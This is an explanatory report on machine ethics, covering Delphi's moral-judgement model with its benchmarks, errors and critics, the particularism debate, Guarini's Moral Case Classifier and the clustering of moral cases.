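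A smaller version of the model reached 86.9 per cent accuracy after training on 0.1 per cent of the data, or about 1,400 items. Training on all the data raised this to 93.2 per cent, roughly halving the errors. The model had probably learned most of what it needed for typical items before fine-tuning, from the text on which Google had trained T5. The kind of example also mattered, since the smaller model did better after training on a mixed 1 per cent of the data (89.7 per cent) than on seven times as many simple phrases without added circumstances (87.1 per cent).

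The team also wrote 259 new situations by starting with a simple act and adding or changing details. Delphi's answers matched people's judgements on 88.7 per cent of them. GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, matched 75.4 per cent when its prompt included three worked examples, and 72.6 per cent with thirty. Both models rated mowing the lawn at night as unacceptable, but only Delphi rated it as acceptable "if you live in the middle of nowhere".

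The best-known series of this kind begins with "killing a bear", which Delphi labelled wrong. It labelled killing a bear to save a child okay, killing one to please a child wrong, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child wrong. This resembles cases B, C and D, where saving a life can justify some acts that are otherwise wrong, but not all. A program that approved of any phrase containing "save a child" would get the bomb case wrong, and GPT-3 did label that act good. But Delphi's answers do not come from a stable rule about bears, since its label for killing one stayed the same for "a cute bear" and changed for "an ugly bear".

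### General models then and now

In the team's tests on the Norm Bank, GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent without examples, and its successors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4 and 79.5 per cent. Jiang and colleagues concluded that general training does not give language models the full ability to predict moral judgements. However, the comparison also measured familiarity with the labelling conventions. Delphi had been trained on over a million items labelled under the same conventions, including when to call an act discretionary, while the other models had to guess them.

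Delphi's results are now mostly of historical interest. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1 reached 96.0 per cent on ETHICS when prompted to plan before answering. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 98.8 per cent for GPT-5 on Moral Stories. OpenAI has since replaced both models. These scores can't be ranked against Delphi's 92.8 per cent because the tests differ. But general models can now label many clear cases correctly without special moral training.

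Scores are much lower when the labels are finer or less obvious. On a version of Scruples with five classes, each model's best score in *ProMoral-Bench* was between 59.0 and 65.6 per cent. GPT-5 scored 51.9 per cent on Social Chemistry with a five-point scale, where guessing would score 20 per cent. It scored only 67.4 per cent on a sample of ETHICS that covered more than commonsense morality. On the virtue part of that sample, all three models tested did worse than a program that always gives the most common label. A correct label also doesn't show whether a model's stated reasons resemble people's, which *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) measures separately.

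### Errors the team found

Delphi's coverage of other cultures' norms was patchy. It labelled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, and the team counted both answers as correct. But it labelled the same greeting okay in Qatar, which the team marked as a mistake, noting that the greeting can even be illegal in some regions. It also labelled eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka normal, although many people there find it unclean and offensive.

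Small changes in wording could reverse Delphi's verdict. It labelled practising drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It labelled torturing a cat "in secret" cruel, but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" okay. It also rated genocide as acceptable "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues attribute errors like this to harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions. METHAD's early error about patients who refused treatment had a similar cause.

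To test Delphi for bias against social groups, the team combined each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with each of 213 groups, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Every group should have every right, so the team counted any rejection as bias. Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of all the statements, but 6.1 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. It rejected none about groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

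Some of these disagreements may have been about the facts, since many poor people cannot in practice exercise the rights they have. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2 per cent. A low rate on this test does not rule out bias elsewhere, because the test uses only explicit statements about rights. Users of the demo found other problems with queries about social groups, such as a query about black people walking towards someone at night. The team had crowdworkers correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 queries from the demo and used the corrections to train a new version, Delphi+. Its error rate on the original rights statements was 0.7 per cent.

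Another version, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit rules. For a query such as "genocide if it creates jobs", it splits the phrase into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts, the whole and several paraphrases. It also applies rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, such as "do not kill". It then looks for a large set of these verdicts with few contradictions and takes a majority vote among them. This improved accuracy on difficult queries from the demo by 3.7 points but reduced it on the Norm Bank by 2.0 points. Unlike the original Delphi, it also lets users see which verdicts went into the final answer.

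### Whose morality Delphi learned

A system trained on many people's verdicts may pick up a general outlook that nobody wrote down. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tried to identify Delphi's outlook by giving it questionnaires that psychologists use with people. They asked each question in several wordings because Delphi's answers depended heavily on phrasing.

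On one questionnaire, Delphi scored highest on personal autonomy, lower on religious purity and lowest on community. On another, it scored higher on care and fairness than on authority, purity and loyalty. On a third, which measures two parts of utilitarian thinking, its answers fully supported the idea that everyone's welfare matters equally, but rejected every statement that harming someone can be justified for a greater good. Fraser and colleagues found that this profile resembled the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, much like the people who had probably supplied most of the labels.

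The match is suggestive, but Delphi's answers to specific cases did not always fit the profile. It approved of diverting a runaway tram so that it would kill one person instead of five, although it had rejected harm for a greater good. It disapproved of pushing a man off a bridge to stop the tram, and of eight other sacrifices of one person for many. Fraser and colleagues also expected a system that judged mostly by autonomy and harm to accept acts that are disgusting but hurt nobody, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it. Delphi condemned all five examples they tried.

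### What a majority label does to a 60/40 split

Fraser and colleagues suspect that the Norm Bank's diversity disappeared because its sources combined several people's answers into a single label. For example, suppose 100 people judge the case (1, 3, 1), where a broken promise saves three people and causes one death, and 60 call it wrong while 40 call it permissible.

Suppose 60 of the 100 labels for an example are "wrong", and let *p* be the probability that a classifier gives to "wrong". If all 100 labels go into the training data, the average loss is −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.6. If only the majority label goes in, the loss is −log *p*, which is smallest at *p* = 1.

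| Training data for this case | Best-fitting *p* | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 labels | 0.6 | Wrong |
| The majority label | 1 | Wrong |
| Nothing, because the case is divisive | Depends on other cases | Depends on other cases |

A classifier trained on the majority label learns to assign near certainty to one answer, even on a question that divides people almost evenly. Training on every label avoids this, but users will see the difference only if the system reports *p* with its answer. Delphi+ used some conflicting labels in training, but a user who receives a single phrase cannot tell that the labels conflicted.

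The classifier is 100 per cent accurate on this case when scored against majority labels, although it disagrees with 40 of the 100 people. If the minority varies from case to case, everyone will sometimes disagree with the system. But if the same 40 people share an outlook and are outvoted every time, the system will disagree with them on every question and always agree with the other 60.

Small panels of annotators add further errors. If 60% of a population judges an act wrong and three people drawn at random from it label each case, the majority says "wrong" with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. More than a third of identical cases then get the label "permissible", which makes real disagreement look like careless labelling. The annotators may also differ from the wider population, in which case the majority label can contradict the view most people hold.

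Abortion is a real example of a question that divides people. An early version of the demo answered "aborting a baby" with "it's murder", and a later one with "it's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 poll by the Pew Research Center in which 59 per cent of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39 per cent wanted it to be illegal. Legality and morality are separate questions, but a user who saw either of Delphi's answers would not have learned that Americans were divided.

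### The case against Delphi and the team's replies

Within weeks of Delphi's release, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argued that no such system could substitute for moral debate. The published version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), calls moral prediction systems unsafe however accurate they are. Jiang and colleagues replied directly to some of the objections in 2022, and their papers at least partly answer the others.

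Talat and colleagues first object to averaging. The average of a crowd's guesses about the weight of an ox can be very accurate, but Talat and colleagues deny that moral questions have answers of this kind. Majorities have accepted slavery, and prejudice against Roma people is still widespread in parts of Europe. Jiang and colleagues compare moral judgements to guesses about the number of marbles in a jar. If there are moral truths, combining many judgements may bring us closer to them, and if there are none, the result still describes what people think. But averaging removes only errors that point in different directions, so it does not remove a prejudice that most people share. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowds have such prejudices, so they want to add principles of justice, an idea they take from Rawls.

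Talat and colleagues also argue that a system built from conflicting judgements will contradict itself. The reply to this objection is stronger, because reflective equilibrium also starts from conflicting judgements. Conflicting data are therefore no obstacle in principle, but Delphi does not reconcile them, as its team admits.

Another complaint is that the Norm Bank mixes morality with other things. Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is health advice, and told Mormons not to drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Fraser and colleagues found that it also called 11 of 16 harmless oddities "wrong", including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Delphi's team included social conventions on purpose, citing psychologists and philosophers who doubt that a clear line separates conventions from morality. This may justify including rudeness in the data, but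 hardly allergies. Even if the line is blurred, people can tell a strange salad from a cruel act, and a system loses that distinction when it calls both "wrong".

Short descriptions also leave out context. The phrase "stealing money if you are bored" omits who is stealing and from whom, and Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone can decide in advance which details matter. They cite an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. Jiang and colleagues can point to the many training items that add a situation or an intention, and to the 259 test situations, but these cover only details that someone has already written down. When an important detail is missing, a careful adviser would ask for it, but Delphi gives a judgement anyway. Jiang and colleagues list longer situations, images and sound as future work.

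The dispute over Delphi's purpose is harder to settle. Jiang and colleagues call the system descriptive, meaning that it predicts people's moral judgements without recommending anything. Talat and colleagues reply that "it's wrong" is itself a moral judgement, so a system that produces such sentences creates and reinforces norms whatever its builders intend. Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports common moral beliefs in many countries without endorsing them. But a survey reports how many people gave each answer and who they were. Delphi could do something similar by returning "about 60 per cent of the American crowdworkers we asked would call this wrong" instead of "it's wrong". That would answer most of Talat and colleagues' objection, though some users might still treat the majority view as advice.

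Finally, Talat and colleagues ask who is responsible for a verdict. Crowdworkers can be held responsible for their own judgements, but they don't control what a model does with them, and the model cannot be held responsible for anything. The Delphi team says that nobody should treat Delphi as a moral authority and that people should decide whether and how to use its output. That is easier when a person reads each verdict than when Delphi is a component of another program. In one of the team's experiments, a program automatically chose between possible next sentences for a story using Delphi's scores.

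## Pattern recognition and similarity between cases

Delphi outputs a judgement on "killing a bear to save a child" without looking up any sentence about bears or children. People often judge in a similar way, recognising that a case is like others they have met rather than checking it against a stated rule, and they may be unable to explain the likeness. Similarly, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise the friend.

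Judgements made without consulting a rule may still follow one. Native English speakers say "a big red bus" rather than "a red big bus", but few of them could state the rule for adjective order, though linguists can. Similarly, a network can learn to sort right acts from wrong ones without anyone giving it a moral principle, but some principle may describe what it has learned.

### Where similarity comes from

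A simple way to judge a new case is to find the most similar old case and copy its verdict. We can measure similarity by how close the cases' features are. The usual distance between two rows is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so B (1, 0, 0) and C (1, 1, 0) are 1 apart, while C and D (1, 1, 5) are 5 apart. If we remove each of the four promise cases in turn and give it the verdict of its nearest neighbour by this measure, we get all four wrong.

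A neural network first turns each case's features into a new set of numbers, and the distance between two cases' numbers determines how similar they are. A small example uses the scores that the hand-chosen weights gave the four cases (1, −1, 2 and −13). Passing each score through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), gives each case a position between 0 and 1.

| Case | Verdict | Nearest case by features | Position | Nearest case by position |
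|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Permissible | B (wrong) | 0.73 | C (permissible) |
| B | Wrong | A and C (both permissible) | 0.27 | D (wrong) |
| C | Permissible | B (wrong) | 0.88 | A (permissible) |
| D | Wrong | C (permissible) | 0.00 | B (wrong) |

Copying the nearest case's verdict now works every time. The weights already fitted all four verdicts, so this doesn't test the method on new cases, but it shows that moral similarity has to come from something other than the raw features. Here it comes from the verdicts, which don't fully determine it. The row (1, 3, 1), where a broken promise saves three people and causes one death, has position 0.99 with these weights and is closest to C, but with the weights from the perceptron rule it has position 0.12 and is closest to D.

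### Moral skill as trained perception

The philosopher Paul Churchland thinks that moral knowledge consists largely of learned similarities like these. In *Rules* (2015), he illustrates the idea with a toy network that recognises emotions in faces. Its 4,096 input cells hold a picture, much as pixels do. Each connects to all 80 cells of a middle layer, making 327,680 connections that each strengthen or weaken the signal passing through. Five output cells stand for happiness, sadness, anger, fear and boredom. Training adjusts the connections until the network responds to the parts of a picture that convey emotion, mostly the mouth and eyebrows, and ignores nearly everything else.

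Churchland (1998), in *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues*, applies the same idea to morality. Every possible pattern of activity in a layer of cells is a point in a space with one dimension per cell. Training divides this space into regions, each with a prototype at its centre representing a typical example of a category. On this account, people perceive an act as theft when it produces activity close enough to their prototype of theft. Churchland sketches a space that separates morally significant acts from insignificant ones, then bad acts from praiseworthy ones, and then lying from cheating, betraying and stealing. He presents the sketch as conjecture. It extends findings from face-recognition networks and is not based on any network trained on moral cases.

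The account fits much of everyday experience. In one of Churchland's examples, a child at school notices Johnny quietly trying to take a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael, perceives a theft and tells Johnny off, all within a second. The child may then learn that Michael had stolen the banana from Johnny earlier. The scene now fits a different prototype, and the child should apologise. Some situations lie near two prototypes at once, such as when a friend has been the target of a trivial but hurtful remark, and telling the friend would be honest but unkind. Churchland also expects that people who grow up with a narrow or distorted set of examples will learn distorted prototypes, as artificial networks do.

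### The case against rules

Churchland gives several reasons for denying that morality is based on rules. An adult chimpanzee will scold a young one that steals food from an infant, and may return the food, although chimpanzees have no language in which to state a rule. His relative Aunt Betty lost all use of language after a stroke but still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. He also describes a congressman who went on television to defend the public display of the Ten Commandments but could name only three when the host asked him to list them.

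This evidence counts against the idea that people consult a list of sentences before they act, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that rules help to form moral skill. Aunt Betty had a lifetime of moral conversation before her stroke. The congressman may have absorbed commandments that he could no longer recite, just as a driver who learned the give-way rules from a book no longer thinks of their wording at a junction.

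Churchland's comparison with other skills also suggests that consulting rules would be too slow. A basketball player who had memorised 10,000 rules could not find the relevant one before the chance to pass had gone. Chess programs can search through huge numbers of moves only because computers work so much faster than brain cells. This is a good objection to looking up rules one by one, but it does not rule out a brain that applies many at once. A rule built into the connections of a network would take no longer to apply than any other learned pattern.

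Andy Clark accepts that much moral expertise is know-how learned from examples, but argues in *Word and Action* (2000) that moral thought depends on how this know-how interacts with language. He has in mind problems that people must solve together. *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* (Tsu, 2020) discusses one of Clark's examples, in which Muslim parents want a school to excuse their daughter from events that bring her physically close to boys, while the head teacher would rather let the girl decide. Clark thinks each side has to state the principles behind its view before they can have an informed debate. Tsu replies that they could tell stories or describe their particular circumstances instead. That seems right, but telling a story also puts a moral outlook into words, which supports Clark's wider point about language.

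Churchland largely conceded this point. In *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition* (2000), he called Clark's essay "a step forward from which there should be no retreat", and described moral thinking as an interplay between wordless processes in the brain and a social world structured by language. His own account of moral argument depends on this concession. He describes the two sides in a dispute about abortion as trying to make each other see the early fetus as more like a clutch of cells or more like a defenceless person. But they do this by giving reasons why the likeness should matter, such as that the fetus has no nervous system or that it has a soul, and a prototype does not supply such reasons by itself.

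### The argument from patterns

Churchland's work became part of a dispute between generalists, who hold that sound moral judgement depends on general principles, and particularists, who deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests Aristotle as the forefather of particularism, because he thought that moral generalisations hold only for the most part and that judgement depends on perception. Jonathan Dancy, a leading modern particularist, argues from holism about reasons. *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (Nate Jackson, 2016) retells Dancy's example that having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if the book turns out to be stolen.

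Holism alone doesn't establish particularism, because a principle can specify when a feature changes direction, as the interaction term for wrongful promises did. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, whose promise story supplied cases B to D, think particularism also makes moral language impossible to learn. Drawing on Tsu's discussions, one can set out their argument in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* as follows:

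1. Moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like, so two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some way that one can describe without moral terms.
2. People have limited minds and learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples.
3. They can then apply the words to an unlimited range of new acts.
4. They could do this only if right acts had something descriptive in common for learners to pick up.
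5. Right acts therefore share a descriptive pattern, and a moral principle could state it.

The argument depends mainly on premises 2 to 4. Premise 1 guarantees only that a complete description of an act fixes its verdict. A table that assigned a verdict to each possible combination of features by coin toss would satisfy it. Nobody could learn such a table from examples, because no verdict in it would give any clue to the others. People handle new cases at least fairly well, so moral verdicts can't be like that. This is a strong reason to think there is some pattern, but the pattern need not be simple or free of exceptions.

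Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, accepts that people learn moral concepts from instances but denies that the instances must resemble each other in a way only generalists can allow. He also suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. The rules a network follows to adjust its weights and compute outputs have no moral content. Dancy does allow principles a modest role. According to Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Dancy thinks a principle can emerge from experience and remind people how important a feature can be.

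The appeal to networks helps Dancy less than it may seem to. A trained network computes a verdict from a description by a fixed formula. If it judged every case correctly, its formula would be a descriptive pattern that fits all the right acts, as premise 4 requires. However, the formula might contain billions of weights, too many for anyone to use it to think through a moral problem or explain one to a child. If a "principle" can be any formula at all, the argument from patterns succeeds but is compatible with much of what particularists care about. Step 5 does not follow from the premises if a principle has to be something people can reason with.

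Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply to connectionists like Churchland that a prototype amounts to a list of alternatives, so that an act is morally significant if it has feature c1 or c2 or c3, and so on. Tsu objects that two acts can satisfy the same list while one is a much more typical example than the other. He is right about simple lists, but closeness to a prototype is also a formula, and it allows for degrees. An act with four of five typical features is closer to the prototype than an act with two, and the formula for counting them needs no moral terms. Differences in typicality therefore show that moral categories may lack neat definitions, but not that they lack a descriptive pattern.

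### Whether right acts have a shape

Some philosophers deny that there is any such pattern. They hold that the acts to which a moral word applies have no natural feature in common, a view called the shapelessness thesis. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) cautiously defends it. The thesis goes back to John McDowell, who argued that however many morally important features we list in natural terms, we may be unable to say in those terms what unites them. He thought people who share a way of life can continue the list because they understand its point.

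In *Naturalism and Normativity*, McNaughton and Rawling help explain this with a comparison to tin openers. Tin openers come in many forms, and physics gives no reason to group them together because it has no concept of purpose. Yet children learn what a tin opener is from a few examples, and they can recognise an unfamiliar design because they know what tin openers are for. If moral words work like this, premise 4 is too strong, because learners could be picking up the point of the word rather than a physical resemblance.

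Tsu's evidence for shapelessness is a series of exceptions. Causing pain usually matters morally, but hardly at all when a nurse takes a blood sample. Lying doesn't matter in a game whose rules allow bluffing. Almost anything can matter in the right circumstances, even the colour of someone's shoelaces if they have promised to wear yellow ones on a date. These examples show that no single feature has the same importance everywhere. They are weaker evidence that no combination of features forms a pattern, because a formula with interactions between features can produce exceptions of this kind. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* also argues that general factors, with no special connection to moral or other evaluative words, can explain why no description seems to capture what such words apply to.

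Writing the exceptions down is harder. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge think that morally wise people must rely on a manageable set of rules, since otherwise they could not reliably notice what matters. Tsu tests this claim on promises. Keeping a promise counts in favour of an act unless someone extracted the promise by force, but it still counts if the force served to protect innocent people. The rule must also exclude promises to kill a friend's enemy or strangle a neighbour's cat, and promises that the other person has released the speaker from. The clause "unless what was promised is immoral" would cover the enemy and the cat, but it contains a moral term, so the rule would no longer state a pattern in purely descriptive language.

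For machine learning, the dispute matters most in unfamiliar cases. A network given only descriptive inputs may do well on acts like those in its training data whichever side is right. If the shapelessness thesis is true, the network should be less reliable than people on new kinds of act, because it has learned the examples' descriptive features but not what they have in common morally. Delphi's approval of genocide "if it creates jobs" looks like such a failure, but a network that had only partly learned a real descriptive pattern would fail in the same way.

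### The Moral Case Classifier

The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested some of these ideas on a network. The version of his Moral Case Classifier that he analysed in 2013 has 57 units: 8 input, 24 hidden, 24 context and 1 output. It classifies cases in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. The descriptions can also include any of six motives, such as revenge or self-defence, and eight consequences, such as the suffering of many innocent people.

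Each name, act, motive and consequence has its own code of eight numbers, and the network receives a case one phrase at a time. After receiving the code for "Jill", the network copies the values of its hidden units to the context units. When the code for "kills" arrives, the hidden units combine it with that copy. This process repeats until the end of the case, so the hidden units' final values reflect the whole description. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

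Guarini tried two ways of training such networks. In straight training, the target is zero until the description is complete, so the network gets one verdict per case. In subcase training, the network learns to classify the case while the description is still coming in. Subcase training worked for some networks that learned nothing useful from straight training, and it was always faster when both methods worked. The shorter descriptions presumably help because the network can learn what one phrase contributes before the next is added.

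Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. He does not report its overall accuracy, but he gives results for one group. Four training cases involved killing someone to escape an imposed burden and were labelled impermissible. Another four involved allowing someone to die for the same purpose and were labelled permissible. There were 33 test cases of each type, and the network gave the expected verdict in all 66. This is good evidence that it had learned something it could transfer to new combinations of features, but it does not show how the network would handle unfamiliar features, because the test cases used the same small vocabulary as the training cases.

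To see how the network had organised the cases, Guarini treated the 24 hidden values for each case as a point in 24-dimensional space. He then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points are most spread out (the first principal component), then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. He plotted 14 of these components by drawing each case as a coloured cone, using its position, size, tilt and colours to show the components' values.

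The first component neatly separated permissible from impermissible cases. Cases generally lay further towards the impermissible end the more they involved killing, revenge or the suffering of many innocent people. Self-defence, escape from an imposed burden and relief from extreme suffering moved them towards the permissible end. Among permissible cases, the fifth component was high for those that involved escaping a burden or saving many innocent lives, and higher still for those that involved both.

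Guarini says that this similarity space comes "for free", because nobody specified which cases were alike. He compares this to children, who learn to recognise moral likenesses that adults rarely spell out. But the verdicts contain some information about similarity. A network with one output has to arrange its cases so that a single weighted sum separates the permissible ones from the impermissible, and this division unsurprisingly dominates the space. The finer groupings are more interesting, because the verdicts did not require them so directly.

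### Thomson's violinist

Guarini wanted to understand how someone can think two cases are alike and still judge them differently. His example comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion. She imagines that you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who needs the use of your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson thinks that you may disconnect yourself, and that pregnancy after rape is similar enough for abortion to be permissible too. An opponent can reply that disconnecting the violinist only allows him to die, whereas abortion kills the fetus.

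The network was trained on verdicts that matched this opponent's view, and it learned that one may let someone die to escape an imposed burden but may not kill for the same reason. Guarini then examined a case of killing to escape a burden, the type of case that represents abortion after rape. The network classified the case as impermissible, and the case lay on the impermissible side of the first component. By his measure of overall distance, however, it was closer to the permissible cases.

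There is no contradiction here, because a verdict and a distance can depend on different things. Suppose each case has only two hidden numbers, and the output is "impermissible" whenever the first number is above zero. The permissible cases are centred on (−1, 3) and the impermissible ones on (1, −3). A case at (0.2, 3) is impermissible, since 0.2 is above zero. But it is only 1.2 from the permissible centre and about 6 from the impermissible one. The output depends on one direction in the space, while the distance takes both into account. (Guarini's network has 24 such numbers, and its output depends on a weighted sum of them.)

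Guarini did not use ordinary distance, which also serves to find the nearest group centre in the clustering procedure from the start of the report. He used Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how widely a group is spread:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the case, μ is the centre of the group (the average of its cases), and S is the group's covariance matrix, a table of how much the cases vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. With one dimension, this is the distance from the centre divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a case is 6 units from the centre of a group with a standard deviation of 3, and 4 units from the centre of a second group with a standard deviation of 1. It scores 2 for the first group and 4 for the second, so it counts as closer to the first group although the second centre is nearer.

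This makes the violinist result less secure. If the permissible cases were more widely scattered, outlying cases would count as close to them for that reason alone. Guarini rules out a different explanation, that one kind of burden case outnumbered the other, but does not compare how scattered the two groups were. He also says he knows of no evidence about which measure matches people's sense of moral similarity, and that a better one may be found.

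The mismatch could still be useful. Someone who judged abortion after rape impermissible but felt it resembled the violinist case would have a reason to reconsider one judgement or the other. People who search for reflective equilibrium look for tensions like this. Guarini's network can't resolve them because it only classifies cases, but he suggests that a second system could receive the values of the network's hidden units and reason about them.

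### Reasons inside the network

Guarini interprets the network's behaviour in terms of contributory reasons. When he entered "Jack kills Jill" with no motive or consequence, the network classified the act as impermissible, although it had not been trained on that description. When he replaced the verb with a code the network had never received and added escape from an imposed burden, it classified the act as permissible. So killing seems to count against an act, and escape from a burden in its favour. In the case that combines them, he suggests, the burden outweighs the killing in the hidden layer, but the reverse holds at the output.

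This requires only a weak kind of contributory reason. In the strong version, a feature always counts in the same direction and by the same amount, like P in the simple promise classifier. In the weak version, the direction is constant, but other features can make the contribution larger or smaller. For example, planning a killing in advance makes it worse in a bank robbery, but careful planning by soldiers in a just war might make their killing less bad by keeping it under control. Guarini adds that a feature may count only under certain conditions. If keeping a promise has become impossible, breaking it may not count against the agent.

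The main rival reading is an extreme form of holism, on which "killing to escape a burden" contributes as an indivisible whole. Guarini thinks this leaves the similarity space unexplained. If killing and escaping a burden had no separate influence, there would be no reason for a case with both to resemble cases with only one. A learner also could not use old cases to judge new ones, because it would have to memorise every combination separately. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), an earlier article by Guarini, had already questioned whether Dancy's view could explain why some analogies are stronger than others.

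Dancy holds a less extreme view, on which a feature can count for or against an act by default, but the context can reverse or cancel this. Guarini objects with the case of a large man stuck in the only exit from a cave, with many people trapped behind him. In one version the others can escape only by killing him, in another only by wounding him badly, and in a third just by asking him to make an effort. Even for someone who thinks all three acts permissible, the killing is much more like the wounding than like the request. Guarini argues that this is because the killing still counts against the act, even though the lives saved outweigh it. If saving the others had cancelled the badness of killing, the first act should be no more troubling than the third.

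The cave example is a good argument that similarity between cases can reveal reasons that aren't apparent from the verdicts alone. But it is only one example, and Dancy can agree that killing still counts against an act there while insisting that other features count differently in different cases. The network can't settle the matter, because if killing always counts against an act in the verdicts it learned from, a network that fits them will probably count it that way too, whether or not this is true of morality. Guarini also warns that findings from such a simple network may not hold for more complex ones.

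### Analogies that people can argue over

Two programs by the computer scientist Bruce McLaren treat similarity differently. Truth-Teller, which he developed with Kevin Ashley in the 1990s, compares two stories about someone deciding whether to tell the truth. People first encode each story, including the relationships between the characters, the actions open to them and the reasons for and against each action. The program then matches the reasons in one story with those in the other and produces a written comparison of the stories.

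SIROCCO does something similar for engineering ethics. It draws on the ethics code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers and on past opinions of the society's review board. The user enters a new case as a sequence of standardised facts, for example that an engineer discovers a danger, tells the client, and then keeps quiet when the client objects. SIROCCO looks for past cases with a similar sequence and suggests which of them, and which parts of the code, may be relevant. Neither program decides what the person should do.

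Suppose someone defends case C by comparing it to missing a lunch date to drive an injured neighbour to hospital. A comparison in the style of Truth-Teller would list the shared reason, that a life was at risk, and perhaps a difference, that an ambulance was already on its way to the neighbour. An opponent can then argue that the difference matters, or that the comparison has left something out. If the comparison were only a distance of 0.15 between two points, the opponent would have no stated reasons to dispute.

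McLaren's programs require people to do more of the work in advance than Guarini's network does. They can compare only the reasons and facts that someone has encoded, and they identify similar reasons using categories that their designers supplied. Guarini's network also receives its features ready-made, but it learns from examples how much they matter and how they combine. The two approaches could be combined, with a network finding cases that might be similar and a program like Truth-Teller setting out the reasons for and against the comparison.

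### Relevant and accidental likeness

The psychologists Arthur Markman and Dedre Gentner object to spatial models of similarity because a single distance doesn't show how two things are alike. Guarini answers that one can also look at the separate components, as he did with escape from a burden. But the components are unlabelled, so he had to work out what each stood for by checking which cases scored high on it. He could do this because he knew all 16 motives, consequences and acts and had a view about which were important. Doing the same for a language model with thousands of dimensions is a much bigger task.

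Distance also doesn't capture the direction of an argument from analogy. Thomson reasons from the violinist, where she expects agreement, to abortion, where she doesn't. Someone sure that abortion after rape is wrong could accept the same likeness and conclude that one must stay connected to the violinist. Guarini suggests that the starting point depends on what the people in the discussion already agree about, or on which judgement fits less well with its neighbours. The first is a fact about the people, so one would have to add it to the model.

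Other similarities are not represented in the space at all. Guarini's examples "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" have no features in common in their descriptions, but both acts gravely violate a person's autonomy. Someone who learns the concept of autonomy may suddenly see the two as much more alike. To make the same connection, Guarini's network would need an input for autonomy, new descriptions of its old cases and further training. He doubts that this resembles what happens in people, who often make such connections quickly.

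A network may also learn to treat cases as alike because of a feature that should not count. If Jill was the agent in most of the permissible training cases, the network could become more likely to judge a new case permissible because her name appears in it. If swapping only the names changes the verdict, the network has this fault. The same kind of test might show that the verdict also changes when the person in danger is the agent's daughter instead of a stranger. Many people think that parents may favour their own children in an emergency, while some think that this is a prejudice like any other, and the test cannot show which view is right.

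## Clustering cases and clustering people

Guarini's network learned from people's verdicts which cases to place close together. Clustering has no verdicts to learn from, so how similar two cases are depends on their features and the units chosen to record them.

### Grouping the promise cases

The procedure that sorted supermarket customers around moving centres is called k-means. It tries to make this sum as small as possible:

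J = Σⱼ Σₓ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

The outer sum runs over the groups and the inner sum over the cases x in group j. The centre μⱼ is the average of those cases, and ‖x − μⱼ‖² is the squared distance from a case to its centre. J is small when each case lies close to the centre of its own group. The user chooses the number of groups, which is the k in the name.

Cases A to D have the rows (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 5), which give promises broken, lives saved and lives lost, in that order. With two groups, the best split leaves D on its own. The centre of A, B and C is (0.67, 0.33, 0), and their squared distances from it add up to 1.33, while D adds nothing because it is its own centre.

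Now suppose someone records deaths in units of ten, so D becomes (1, 1, 0.5). The facts have not changed, but the best split is now A and B against C and D.

| Split | J, deaths counted singly | J, deaths counted in tens |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} and {D} | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| {A} and {B, C, D} | 17.33 | 0.83 |
| {A, B} and {C, D} | 13 | 0.625 |
| {A, C} and {B, D}, the permissible and the wrong | 14 | 1.625 |

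Neither winning split separates the permissible acts from the wrong ones, and no other choice of units would do so. A and B differ only in the promise, and C and D only in the deaths. Pairing the cases by verdict keeps both of those differences within the groups and adds the difference in lives saved to each group. So as long as lives saved have any weight, {A, B} and {C, D} will have a lower J than the split by verdict. k-means does separate the verdicts if it is given the positions that the S-shaped curve gave the cases, but those positions came from weights that already fitted the verdicts.

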